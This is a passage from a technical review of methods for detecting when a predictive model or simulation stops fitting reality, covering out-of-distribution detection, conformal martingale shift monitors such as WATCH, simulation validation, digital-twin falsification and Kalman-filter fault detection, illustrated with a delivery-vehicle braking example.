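In the related task of out-of-distribution detection, a detector decides for each input separately whether it comes from the training distribution. The detector trains only on data from that distribution. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when this task is learnable. They call it learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as its training data grow, no matter which out-of-distribution data from a given class of possibilities appear later.

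A detector cannot learn to recognize unfamiliar data if familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap and nothing else restricts them. The best way to classify an input that either source could produce depends on how often the unfamiliar source produces it, and the training data contain nothing from that source. Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, the task is learnable for detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

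Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic because they drop the requirement that engineers can say in advance how many training examples will be enough. Even so, they show that OOD detection may not be learnable even when ordinary and OOD data don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite training set has gaps between its examples, and a gap may contain either ordinary conditions that have not come up yet or OOD conditions.

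The task becomes learnable if familiar and unfamiliar data are always more than a known distance τ (tau) apart. The detector then accepts any input within τ of a training example and rejects everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. If the familiar data also fit inside a region of known size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need.

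Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because benchmark datasets have convenient properties. A detector trained on street scenes should easily recognize an underground car park as unfamiliar. Gradual changes are harder to detect, because a road that loses a little grip each week leaves no gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

### Measuring harm instead of change

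A monitor can test directly for bad predictions. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) defines a shift as harmful if it raises the model's average loss by more than a chosen tolerance. The paper's monitor calculates an upper bound on the old loss from held-out data and a lower bound on the new loss from outcomes as they arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance.

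The monitor checks the lower bound after each outcome, so the bound has to hold at all of those checks simultaneously. An ordinary confidence bound is valid for one check at a sample size fixed in advance. When Podkopaev and Ramdas rechecked a bound with a nominal 10% error rate as data came in, its false-alarm rate soon passed 10%. Their own bounds, which remain valid even if the new data keep drifting, kept the chance of ever raising a false alarm below the chosen limit.

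The experiments show that human intuition predicts harm poorly. A network trained on clean MNIST digits still worked well under several corruptions, including blur. Only moving the digit within the image, which a person would barely notice, was consistently harmful. On CIFAR-10, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful.

One version of the test averages the loss over the whole period since deployment, which can hide a late change. Suppose a model errs 5% of the time for 10,000 predictions and 25% of the time afterwards. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the average takes another 3,333 predictions to reach the 10% threshold, even with no statistical uncertainty. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every observation, much as CUSUM in effect does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023)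 shows for its own scheme that the expected delay shrinks as the harm grows. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) still compares the average loss since deployment with its original level.

All this requires outcomes, although they may arrive late. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces outcomes with a second model that estimates the first model's error from the input alone. The estimates can be poor as long as they tend to rank large errors above small ones. The researchers use labelled data to choose a threshold on the estimated error that separates large errors from small ones. The monitor then raises an alarm when the share of new inputs above that threshold has clearly grown.

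They tested this on thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets and checked its alarms against the same test run on true errors. Their monitor caught 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A version that simply averaged the estimated errors caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. They also trained income classifiers on 2014 US census data from single states and applied them to other states and later years. On these real shifts, the monitor caught only 48% of the harmful ones, though just 2% of its alarms were false.

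The false-alarm guarantee assumes that inputs that look difficult but turn out fine don't become more common. For the fleet, a winter of frosty mornings on rough concrete could break this assumption. And because the second model also uses only inputs, it can't detect polishing that leaves those inputs unchanged. Amoukou and colleagues' method takes fewer resources to find harm that shows in the inputs, but it can't overcome this limit.

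### Betting that nothing has changed

Conformal test martingales control false alarms without a model of either the old data or the change. They assume only that the data are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a series of bets.

The monitor first gives each observation a strangeness score. This can be the size of the model's error if outcomes are available, or the distance to the nearest earlier input if they are not.

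It then turns the new score into a conformal p-value, which is the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are larger than it, with ties broken at random. If a vehicle has 99 earlier errors and the new one is the third largest of the 100, the p-value lies between 0.02 and 0.03. As long as the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the errors.

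A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the next p-value will be small. A simple bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.025 multiplies it by 1.475 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average multiplier is exactly 1 and the game is fair, so a large increase in wealth is evidence that something has changed.

Suppose the road deteriorates and every new error is larger than the old median, so that the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The gambler's wealth then typically reaches 100 after about 21 observations. But the same bet usually loses money while conditions are normal. After 100 ordinary observations, typical wealth is about 0.01, and winning back the loss doubles the time wealth takes to reach 100 once the road deteriorates. Prinster and colleagues spread the money over several ways of betting, one of which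 never loses, so total wealth cannot fall below 0.2. This lower limit has a similar purpose to the floor in CUSUM.

The monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches c times the initial stake. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this ever happening is at most 1/c if nothing has changed. If a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and stops on reaching c, a fair game leaves average wealth no higher than 1. The gamblers who stop contribute at least c times the probability of stopping to that average, so the probability can't exceed 1/c. A threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, even if the monitor runs forever.

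CUSUM, by contrast, will eventually raise a false alarm. Engineers who can accept this can start a new gambler at every observation and raise an alarm when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches c. The average time to a false alarm is then at least c observations. In 2022, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo developed a general theory of such monitors, which they called e-detectors. An e-detector combines the wealth of gamblers who start at successive times, and their games may be fair or unfavourable to them.

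### How WATCH separates the causes

An ordinary conformal martingale raises an alarm at any departure from exchangeability, including a harmless one. WATCH avoids some alarms over harmless changes by reweighting the old observations. Each weight is proportional to how common that kind of input is now, divided by how common it was before. A classifier similar to the domain classifier above estimates this ratio as data arrive by learning to tell old inputs from new.

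For example, suppose 10 of a vehicle's 100 calibration stops took place in frost, and the model's errors were larger in those 10 than in any of the others. In winter, half the stops are frosty. Without weights, about half the new p-values would fall below 0.1, and the gambler would win quickly. With weights, each frosty calibration stop counts nine times as much as a warm one, so the 10 frosty stops carry half the total weight. The p-values spread out evenly again, and the gambler wins nothing. If the calibration data contain no frosty stops, weighting cannot correct for the frost, and the alarm should sound.

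WATCH runs two martingales in parallel. One looks only at the inputs and decides when the weighting should start. The main one looks at prediction errors, so it needs outcomes. Prinster and colleagues read the two together:

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Grows | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which the weights have absorbed |
| Grows | Alarm | Covariate shift too severe for the weights |
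| Stays low | Alarm | Concept shift |

They illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. A shift towards young adults, who are well represented in the training data, is a mild covariate shift. A shift towards much older patients is a severe one. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children causes a concept shift. The scheme can miss one of two simultaneous changes. If the population aged just as the microbe arrived, both martingales would grow and the scheme would identify only the ageing. An alarm in the second row can also mean that the classifier used to compute the weights performs poorly. In one synthetic test, the same shift raised an alarm with logistic regression but not with a neural network.

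The experiments use three tabular datasets, on medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors, and corrupted versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the medical data, Prinster and colleagues simulated a harmless shift towards younger, better-educated patients. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though the share of correct prediction intervals had risen. WATCH narrowed the intervals and raised no alarm. In tests with mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, WATCH averaged 12.2 unnecessary alarms against 34.3 for the ordinary martingale, but it missed slightly more alarms that were needed, 6.6 against 5.9.

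The table below shows the average measured delay, in observations, in detecting harmful concept shifts. In the first three columns, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%. In the last two, the average time to a false alarm is set at 20,000 observations.

| Dataset | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas's test | WATCH, restarting | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarting |
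|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected changes three to five times faster than Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which tracks loss directly. The restarting versions were much closer, and on the bicycle data there was no real difference in detection speed, although WATCH ran in about a second and the other test took over two minutes. WATCH was no faster than the ordinary martingale, so its speed comes from the betting rather than the weights, which serve to reduce unnecessary alarms. The comparison with the loss-tracking test is somewhat uneven, because that test responds only to a rise in the chosen loss, whereas a martingale can also grow in response to other changes in the errors.

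### The assumption that was missing

The first four versions of the WATCH paper contained a false theorem that the weighted p-values are independent for any data distribution, provided the weights are correct. Prinster and colleagues found the error when they used the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review their theory. The fifth version adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which requires that the next observation does not depend on the order of past observations once their unordered collection is known.

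Their counterexample uses only three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. The third is 1 if the first two were 0 then 1, it is 0 if they were 1 then 0, and otherwise it is another fair coin flip. Each p-value is evenly spread on its own, but the second helps predict the third. A gambler who bets only when the second p-value is below 0.5 earns 8.3% on average from that bet, even though the data model is correct. The game is no longer fair, so Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms.

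The correction doesn't affect the case that WATCH monitors, covariate shift with independent observations, because that case meets the condition automatically. The delivery vehicle might not meet it if successive sensor errors are correlated, because the next error then depends on the most recent one and their order matters even when the road has not changed.

The software also departs from the theory by comparing every new observation with the same fixed calibration set once the weighting starts, so the p-values are not fully independent. If the errors in that set happened to be unusually small, every later error would look a little too large, and the gambler's winnings could slowly grow even if the road had not changed. Drawing new calibration data for each observation would restore the guarantee. Using a very large calibration set is more practical, but the 1/c limit is then only approximate.

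## How do engineers establish where a simulation can be trusted?

Monitors such as WATCH compare new data with data from a period when the model worked, so someone first has to find out where the model works. Engineers who build simulations do this in two stages. In verification, they check that the computer solves the model's equations accurately. In validation, they compare its results with measurements. A program may compute v²/2B to ten decimal places and still predict the wrong stopping point for the delivery vehicle, because the road allows less braking than B.

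*A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) distinguishes the validation domain, the conditions in which engineers have run experiments, from the application domain, the conditions in which the system will operate. The two rarely coincide, so *Model Validation and Prediction*, part of a 2012 report by the US National Research Council, finds that simply declaring a model "validated" is not justified. A proper statement specifies the predicted quantity, the accuracy and the conditions. For the delivery fleet, it might read "stopping distance to within 5%, on dry asphalt between 5 and 30 °C, at up to 10 m/s".

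Engineering bodies have written standards for assessing simulations. For medical devices, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40 in 2018, which sets out how to grade a model's credibility according to the risk involved, using factors such as the quality of its code and the form of its equations. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) see a significant gap between such guidelines and a procedure engineers could run on a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with data from one physical system.

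### Carrying an error to untested conditions

Roy and Oberkampf work through an example with made-up measurements from a wind tunnel designed to run at eight times the speed of sound. Air cools as it expands through the tunnel, and below 80 K it may condense and damage the objects under test. A single run of the simulation predicts a temperature of 85.3 K, which looks safe.

Engineers begin with verification. The simulation divides the tunnel into cells, and it gives 85.31 K with 128 cells, 85.82 K with 256 and 85.95 K with 512. The trend points to an exact solution of about 86.0 K, so the coarsest grid is off by 0.69 K. The engineers multiply this error by a safety factor of 1.25 and allow 0.86 K for numerical error.

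Validation is harder because the tunnel will run at 20 MPa, while the experiments stop at 12 MPa. At each tested pressure, Roy and Oberkampf plot the cumulative distributions of the measured and predicted temperatures and take the area between the two curves as the model's error. The error is 3.1 K at 7 MPa, 2.89 K at 10 MPa and 2.8 K at 12 MPa. A straight line through these points falls to 2.30 K at 20 MPa, which would suggest that the model is more accurate there than at any tested pressure.

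They therefore add the half-width of a 95% prediction interval, which widens with distance from the tests. By their formula, the half-width is 0.36 K at 10 MPa but 0.97 K at 20 MPa, which brings the allowance for model error to 3.27 K. Once they include both allowances and the uncertainty in the inputs, the chance of condensation could be anywhere from 0 to 25%. The result is a range because they represent ignorance as an interval and do not assume that any value in it is more likely than another.

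The added 0.97 K covers scatter around the line, but it assumes that the line continues. In the experiments, air flows smoothly along the tunnel wall, whereas at 20 MPa it may become turbulent. Roy and Oberkampf know this and allow for it separately by varying the effective width of the tunnel. If they had not known, three errors measured in smooth flow would not have revealed it.

Engineers can also try to correct a simulation's error. The National Research Council describes a model of falling balls that includes gravity but not air resistance. It predicts a bowling ball's drop time well, but not a basketball's or a baseball's. Adding a correction that depends on the ball's size and density fixes the predictions for all three. The council warns that engineers can claim accuracy for such corrections only close to the data. A correction can also compensate for a wrong parameter, such as a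 poor estimate of gravity, so a good fit doesn't show that either the correction or the parameter is right.

### How much of the operating range do the tests cover?

The National Research Council says that no rigorous definition of "close" exists. On a chart of radius against density, a softball lies inside the triangle formed by the three tested balls and a golf ball lies outside it, which seems to favour trusting the prediction for the softball. But a softball also has a different surface, which isn't on the chart.

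A simple coverage metric divides the volume of the tested region by the volume of the operating range. The result depends heavily on how engineers draw the tested region. They can draw a box from the lowest to the highest tested value of each variable, or a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every test point.

Suppose engineers test each of n variables at its lowest and highest values while holding the others at the middle of their ranges. The box bounded by those extremes contains every combination of values within those ranges, but the convex hull of the test points fills only 1/n! of the box's volume (1 divided by 1 × 2 × … × n).

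| Variables | Tests | Covered by the box | Covered by the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 100% | 17% |
| 5 | 10 | 100% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 20 | 100% | 0.00003% |

The box is far too large, because it includes combinations nobody has tested, such as a vehicle that is fast, heavily loaded and cold all at once. But a monitor that raised an alarm whenever conditions left the hull would be useless with ten variables, because the alarm would sound almost all the time, whether or not the model was accurate. Testing every corner of the box would solve this problem, but it would take 1,024 tests for ten variables and over a million for twenty.

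Even a hull around the tested conditions can include conditions where the simulation is unreliable. If engineers test braking on ice at −15 °C and on a dry road at 20 °C, the hull includes 0 °C, where ice starts to melt and is especially slippery.

Engineers can use a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input affects the prediction, to drop the variables that hardly matter and focus their tests on the rest. But it only works for variables that the model contains, so it would not reveal that grip is missing from the list.

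### Domains that a computer can check

Engineers often record a model's limits in a report that the next user never reads. The simulation theorist Bernard Zeigler proposed "experimental frames", formal descriptions of the conditions an experiment exposes a model to. Van Mierlo and colleagues later applied the idea to "validity frames", which describe the conditions under which a model is accurate enough.

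*A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (Braun, Steimle and colleagues, 2024) turns this into something a computer can check for driving simulations. Each component of the simulation gets a contract, made up of an assumption that lists operating conditions and a guarantee of how accurate the component is when they hold. A tyre model's contract might assume dry asphalt, 5 to 30 °C and speeds up to 10 m/s, and guarantee that stopping distances are accurate to within 5%. Vehicle makers write a similar list of permitted conditions for the vehicle itself, called the operational design domain.

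Engineers also write a contract for each test they want to simulate. A simulation is good enough for the test if it assumes no more than the test provides and guarantees at least as much as the test requires. The tyre model is good enough for a stop at 8 m/s and 20 °C that needs 10% accuracy, but not for the same stop at 2 °C. If several simulations are good enough, engineers can choose the one that needs the least computation. If none is, they can use the same algebra to work out the requirements for the missing component.

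Engineers can also derive monitors from the contracts. A program checks the values recorded during a run against the contract's conditions and reports which variable violated them and when. Monitoring is useful even after careful planning, because a component may contain programming errors or be accurate at low and high speeds but not in between.

Braun and colleagues haven't yet tested their concept on real simulation libraries. They also assume that connecting components introduces no new errors, although a network delay between two simulators could introduce some. They accept that any list of driving conditions is incomplete. A monitor built from the tyre contract would therefore detect the first frost but miss polishing.

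### Validation that continues during use

Engineers can keep checking a simulation's predictions instead of checking the conditions. In *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, Mertens and Denil (2025) take the metrics that engineers use to validate a model before deployment and apply them to live data. They test this on a laboratory gantry crane, about 50 by 70 cm, that lifts a small container, carries it sideways and lowers it. After each run, a computer compares the measured position, speed and swing angle with the simulated values. For each metric, the alarm threshold is the highest value seen in ten normal runs.

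Mertens and Denil wanted to imitate worn bearings, which would slow the crane's cart, but they could not tighten the cart's screws by the same amount each time. So they raised the cart's top speed in the simulation by 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20%, which made the real cart slower than the simulated one. They made ten runs at each setting.

The results depended on the metric. Root-mean-square error detected gaps of at least 5% in the speed data, 10% in the position data and 15% in the swing-angle data. Average relative error detected even the 2% gap in the position data but did not work properly for swing angle. Total normalised Euclidean distance, which divides each error by the spread of the simulated values, often stayed below its threshold even when the gap was large. Every metric had responded well in an earlier simulation study with the wrong rope length, so that study did not reliably show which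 ones would work on the real crane. The comparison isn't perfect, because changing the simulated top speed also changed the path the controller planned.

The thresholds are also crude. If normal runs vary at random, the eleventh has a one-in-eleven chance of exceeding the highest of the first ten on any given metric and causing a false alarm. Checking several metrics raises that risk, and collecting more normal runs would lower it. The National Research Council warns of a related problem with statistical tests of whether a model's error is zero. They fail to reject a badly wrong model when the data are noisy, and they reject a very useful one when there is enough data. The council prefers to estimate the error and compare it with a stated tolerance.

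After an alarm, Mertens and Denil re-estimate the model's parameters. The cart's real top speed averaged 0.282 m/s. Their estimates averaged 0.294 m/s when the search started from the simulated top speed, and 0.279 m/s when it started 10% lower. Updating a twin this way restores its predictions, but it doesn't restore a guarantee based on the old parameters, such as the delivery vehicle's braking proof.

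Engineers using live data also can't order the crane to repeat a move or try an unusual one, because it has to do its job. They can therefore validate the model only in conditions that normal work happens to produce. Outdoors, a gust of wind could push the container off course and look like a fault.

### Finding the part that is wrong

Two errors in a simulation can cancel out. *Subtrace-Conditional Validation of Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li, 2026) demonstrates this with a single-server queue. In the "real" system, itself a simulation, an average of one customer arrives per minute and the server can handle two. In the faulty model, 1.5 customers arrive per minute and the server can handle 2.5. A customer's average time in such a system is 1 divided by the service rate minus the arrival rate, so it is one minute in both cases.

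One test ranks each real outcome among the simulated ones. If the model is right, the ranks are spread evenly, much like the p-values in a conformal test. When the test was applied to the average waiting time over 40 runs, a faulty model passed easily (p = 0.758).

Ghasemloo and colleagues then replaced one simulated input at a time with its recorded values. With the real arrivals and the model's overly fast server, the theoretical average time dropped to 40 seconds. With the model's arrivals and the real server, it rose to two minutes. The model failed both tests (p < 0.001), and the ranks were almost as uneven as possible.

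Hidden errors like these matter as soon as someone uses the model to plan a change. If arrivals rose by half, the real average time would double to two minutes, but the faulty model would predict four.

The method can also locate an error. In a second experiment, jobs passed through three stations in a row, and the model wrongly gave the second station an average service time of two minutes instead of one. The researchers tried all 16 combinations of recorded and simulated inputs over a 12-hour day, though the combination with every input recorded needed no simulation. The mismatch was much smaller whenever they used recorded service times for the second station. They also used a regression tree to rank the inputs by how much of the mismatch each explained, and correctly identified that station as the main source.

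This approach assumes that the simulation's logic is right and only its inputs can be wrong. For the delivery fleet, it could trace an error to the simulation's assumed value for tyre grip if the vehicles recorded grip. It is not designed to find a missing mechanism, such as a tyre riding up on water.

### Why matching the records is not enough

Engineers mostly use a twin to choose between actions, so it has to predict what would happen if someone took them. In a paper first posted in 2023, Cornish and colleagues define a twin as interventionally correct if, for almost every starting state and every sequence of actions, its outcomes have the same distribution as those that would really follow from taking those actions in that state. The twin has to predict how often each outcome would occur, but not exactly what would happen in any individual case.

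Records of past behaviour can be misleading about where a simulation can be trusted. In one example, engineers test a car's digital twin on data from a fleet. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads, but a car with old pads skids. Drivers know the age of their pads and avoid braking hard on old ones, but the data don't include pad age. The records therefore show hard braking working well, so they match a twin that describes only cars with new pads and make a correct twin of the whole fleet appear wrong.

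Pad age is an unmeasured confounder, a factor that affects both the action and the outcome but is missing from the data. More data of the same kind will not help. The cars whose drivers never braked hard might have needed 9 m to stop if they had, or they might have needed 20 m. The records are identical in both cases because those stops never happened, yet a twin that is correct in one case is wrong in the other. Cornish and colleagues prove more generally that if there is any chance that the people in the data did something other than the action sequence of interest, even infinitely many records can't determine what that sequence would have caused. Nobody can therefore certify a twin from such records without further assumptions.

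The usual assumption is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that each action depended only on recorded information and perhaps on independent chance. A randomised trial ensures this. The assumption also holds if the recorded state and the actions fully determine what happens next, which may be reasonable to assume for some simple physical systems.

An automatic vehicle has an advantage over a human driver here because, if it logs everything its controller uses, its actions depend only on recorded information. But a controller that always responds to the same readings in the same way leaves no record of what any other action would have done. Occasional hard test stops at random moments would provide the missing data.

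### Proving a twin wrong

Engineers can still show that a twin is wrong without such assumptions. Cornish and colleagues build on bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. These bounds use the real outcome wherever someone took the action, and the best and worst possible outcomes everywhere else.

Suppose the fleet's vehicles braked hard in 60% of emergency stops and needed 9 m on average. Suppose also that no stop could take less than 5 m or more than 25 m. If every vehicle had braked hard, the average would have been between

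0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4 m and 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 25 = 15.4 m.

A twin that predicts an average of 7 m or 16 m must be wrong, whatever the hidden confounders, but the bounds don't rule out one that predicts 9 m or 14 m. The gap between the bounds is 40% of the possible range because 40% of the vehicles took a different action, so the bounds are tight only for common actions.

Sequences of actions make this harder, since few patients receive exactly the same doses for four hours in a row. With Manski's bounds, researchers can group patients only by their condition at the start. Cornish and colleagues derive bounds for narrower groups, such as patients whose sodium is still high after two hours. If a patient's treatment departs from the sequence, they still include the patient if the readings up to that point fit the group, and then assign the best or worst possible outcome. They prove that nobody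 can tighten these bounds without adding assumptions.

To turn the bounds into a test, they calculate confidence intervals for the bound and for the twin's own average, and reject the twin only if these intervals don't overlap. The intervals are valid for any sample size, provided the records are independent and come from the same distribution.

### A simulated patient and 11,677 real ones

Cornish and colleagues tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They selected 11,677 patients with sepsis and followed each for four hours. The actions were hourly doses of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure, which they sorted into 25 combinations.

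They used 583 patients to choose what to test and kept the other 11,094 for the tests. Each hypothesis concerned Pulse's average for one quantity in one group of patients under one treatment sequence, and stated either that this average was at least the lower bound or that it was at most the upper bound. They tested 1,442 hypotheses on 14 quantities against 26,115 simulated patients. To put limits on the possible outcomes, they clipped each quantity to the range between the 20th and 80th percentiles in the relevant group, so extreme values counted for less.

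They rejected 85 hypotheses, with at most a 5% chance of even one false rejection among all 1,442. The rejections covered nine quantities.

| Quantity | Rejected | Tested | Starting value in Pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 24 | 94 | default |
| Sodium | 21 | 94 | default |
| Potassium | 13 | 94 | default |
| Skin temperature | 10 | 86 | default |
| Calcium | 5 | 88 | default |
| Glucose | 5 | 96 | default |
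| Arterial carbon dioxide | 3 | 70 | default |
| Bicarbonate | 2 | 90 | default |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 | 154 | patient's own |

Pulse's chloride and skin temperature values were consistently too low, and its sodium and glucose values were consistently too high. The researchers could set a simulated patient's age, sex, weight, heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate, but Pulse started everything else at default values. All but two of the rejections involve quantities that started at a default (last column), so some of the errors may come from those starting values rather than from how Pulse simulates treatment. Either way, a doctor should not rely on those outputs for these patients.

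Manski's original bounds rejected only 22 of 690 hypotheses (3%), compared with 6% for the narrower groups, so the narrower groups were worth the extra work.

Comparing Pulse directly with the records would have been misleading. For bicarbonate, Cornish and colleagues show two cases, and Pulse's average is closer to the recorded average in the one where the test rejects Pulse. For glucose, they show two pairs of histograms that look almost the same, yet the test rejects Pulse in only one of them. The results differ because the unrecorded outcomes allow for more confounding in some cases than in others.

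### When a test finds nothing wrong

The tests did not reject the other 1,357 hypotheses, including all 162 about heart rate. This does not show that Pulse simulates heart rate correctly. The bounds may have been too wide because few patients received the treatment in question, or the group may have been too small. The method is also deliberately cautious. When Cornish and colleagues calculated the intervals less conservatively, they rejected 281 hypotheses instead of 85 on the same data, although that calculation relies on approximations and may wrongly reject some hypotheses.

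If a hypothesis survives, it therefore shows only that these records do not contradict the average heart rate that Pulse predicts for these groups under these treatments. Concluding that the twin is right requires a randomised experiment, or a good reason to believe that nothing important is missing from the records. Rejections support a much firmer conclusion, but they too concern averages, and a twin that is wrong about sodium may still be good enough for a purpose that doesn't depend on sodium.

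The method also assumes that the world doesn't change between the test and the twin's use. If the real response to an action changes, so does the set of correct twins. As the delivery fleet polishes its road, the engineers would have to repeat the tests on new records and correct for the repeated testing.

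## How do control systems detect that their model no longer fits?

A controller that contains a model of its machine can check that model many times a second. It sends the model the same commands it sends the machine, subtracts the predicted response from the measured one, and tests whether the difference, called the residual, is too large to be noise. Engineers call this analytical redundancy because the equations replace a duplicate sensor. Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, divide the method into two stages, generating the residual and deciding whether it justifies an alarm.

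The classical method raises an alarm when an output crosses a fixed limit. Isermann, in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, objects that such checks give little insight into a fault and usually do not allow a diagnosis. A fixed limit would also miss the fault in a delivery vehicle that decelerates at 3 m/s² when the controller has commanded 5 m/s², because 3 m/s² is within any sensible limit.

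### Testing a Kalman filter's errors

If a model runs without correction, its estimates drift away from the machine's actual state even when nothing is wrong, because small errors add up. A Kalman filter prevents this by correcting the estimates after every measurement.

A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 5 m/s². The model predicts a speed of 9.5 m/s a tenth of a second later, but the sensor reads 9.9 m/s. Engineers call the difference, 0.4 m/s, the innovation. Its variance S is the variance of the prediction plus the variance of the sensor noise. If both are 0.02, S is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.2 m/s, so this innovation is two standard deviations from zero. The filter then moves its estimate towards the reading by a fraction of the innovation equal to the prediction variance divided by S. Here that fraction is half, so the next prediction starts from 9.7 m/s.

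When the model is right, a Kalman filter's innovations, or prediction errors, average zero and are uncorrelated with each other. If they were correlated, the filter could use one error to improve its next prediction, but it already makes the best linear prediction. With Gaussian noise, the innovations are also independent. In 1971, R. K. Mehra and J. Peschon proposed detecting faults by testing whether innovations still have these properties.

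With several measurements, the innovation r becomes a vector and S becomes a matrix that also includes how the errors vary together. The test statistic is r′S⁻¹r, which in effect converts the errors into independent Gaussian variables with variance 1 and sums their squares. The sum follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per measurement. For two measurements, the chance that it exceeds t is e^(−t/2), and setting this to 1% gives a threshold of 2 ln 100 ≈ 9.21.

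Two speed sensors on one vehicle share a prediction, so their innovations (the differences between the readings and the prediction) might have a correlation of 0.8. If both readings are 0.4 m/s above the prediction, the statistic is 4.4. If one is 0.4 m/s above and the other 0.4 m/s below, it is 40, far over the threshold, even though neither reading looks unusual on its own.

On the polished street, the vehicle loses 0.3 m/s in each tenth of a second instead of 0.5. The filter partly hides this because each correction pulls its estimate back towards the readings. The gap would otherwise grow by 0.2 m/s at each step, but the corrections make the innovation settle at an average of 0.4 m/s. A test at the 1% level then gives an alarm on only 28% of single readings. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* (2026) uses a test on the average of several recent innovations.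 Averaging four innovations would raise the vehicle's alarm rate from 28% to 92%. However, at the 1% level, ten tests a second would still give a false alarm about every ten seconds, which is far too often for driving. Engineers can run CUSUM on the innovations instead.

The share of faults a threshold catches depends on how far they shift the residual, not only on the threshold's false-alarm rate. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) gives false-alarm rates of 4.6% for a limit of two standard deviations and 0.3% for three, and lists 95.4% and 99.7% as the matching detection probabilities. But 95.4% and 99.7% are the shares of healthy residuals that stay within the limits. If a fault shifted the residual by one standard deviation, the residual would cross the three-standard-deviation limit only 2.3% of the time.

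### Which part has changed?

A parity relation is an equation between commands and readings that holds as long as nothing is faulty. Engineers derive one by eliminating everything they cannot measure. Nyberg and Nielsen (1997), in *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*, show how to do this for linear systems. In slightly simplified notation, they stack a window of readings into a vector Y and write

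Y = Ox + QU + HV + PF

where x is the unknown starting state, U the commands, V the unknown disturbances and F the fault. The matrices O, Q, H and P come from the model. The next step is to find weights w that cancel the unknown state and disturbances, so that w′O = 0 and w′H = 0. This leaves

w′(Y − QU) = w′PF

The left side contains only known quantities, and apart from noise it is zero unless there is a fault.

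The test needs no assumption about the starting state, because that state cancels. A Kalman filter does need one, and *Sparse Fault Detection in Linear Systems* (2026) points out that a test on the filter's innovations guarantees its false-alarm rate only if the real starting state follows the assumed distribution. The two methods are otherwise closely related. Gustafsson derives a formal relationship between them in *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, and Nyberg and Nielsen show that every linear residual generator contains a parity relation.

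Different weights cancel different faults, so engineers can build a bank of residuals that each respond to some faults and ignore others. The delivery vehicle could compare its wheel-speed sensor, its accelerometer and its brake command in pairs:

| What has changed | Speed drop against accelerometer | Accelerometer against brake command | Speed drop against brake command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of the speed sensor | responds | no response | responds |
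| Accelerometer | responds | responds | no response |
| Brakes or road | no response | responds | responds |

Each row has its own pattern of alarms, which identifies it. The pattern cannot distinguish worn brakes from a worn road, because both reduce the response to the same command.

False alarms are especially harmful to this kind of reasoning, as Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025) explain in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*. For example, if the road has lost grip but only the accelerometer-against-command residual has raised an alarm, the accelerometer and the road are both still possible causes. If the speed-against-accelerometer residual then gives a false alarm, an accelerometer fault becomes the only single fault that explains both alarms, and a mechanic replaces a working accelerometer.

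### How large a residual is too large?

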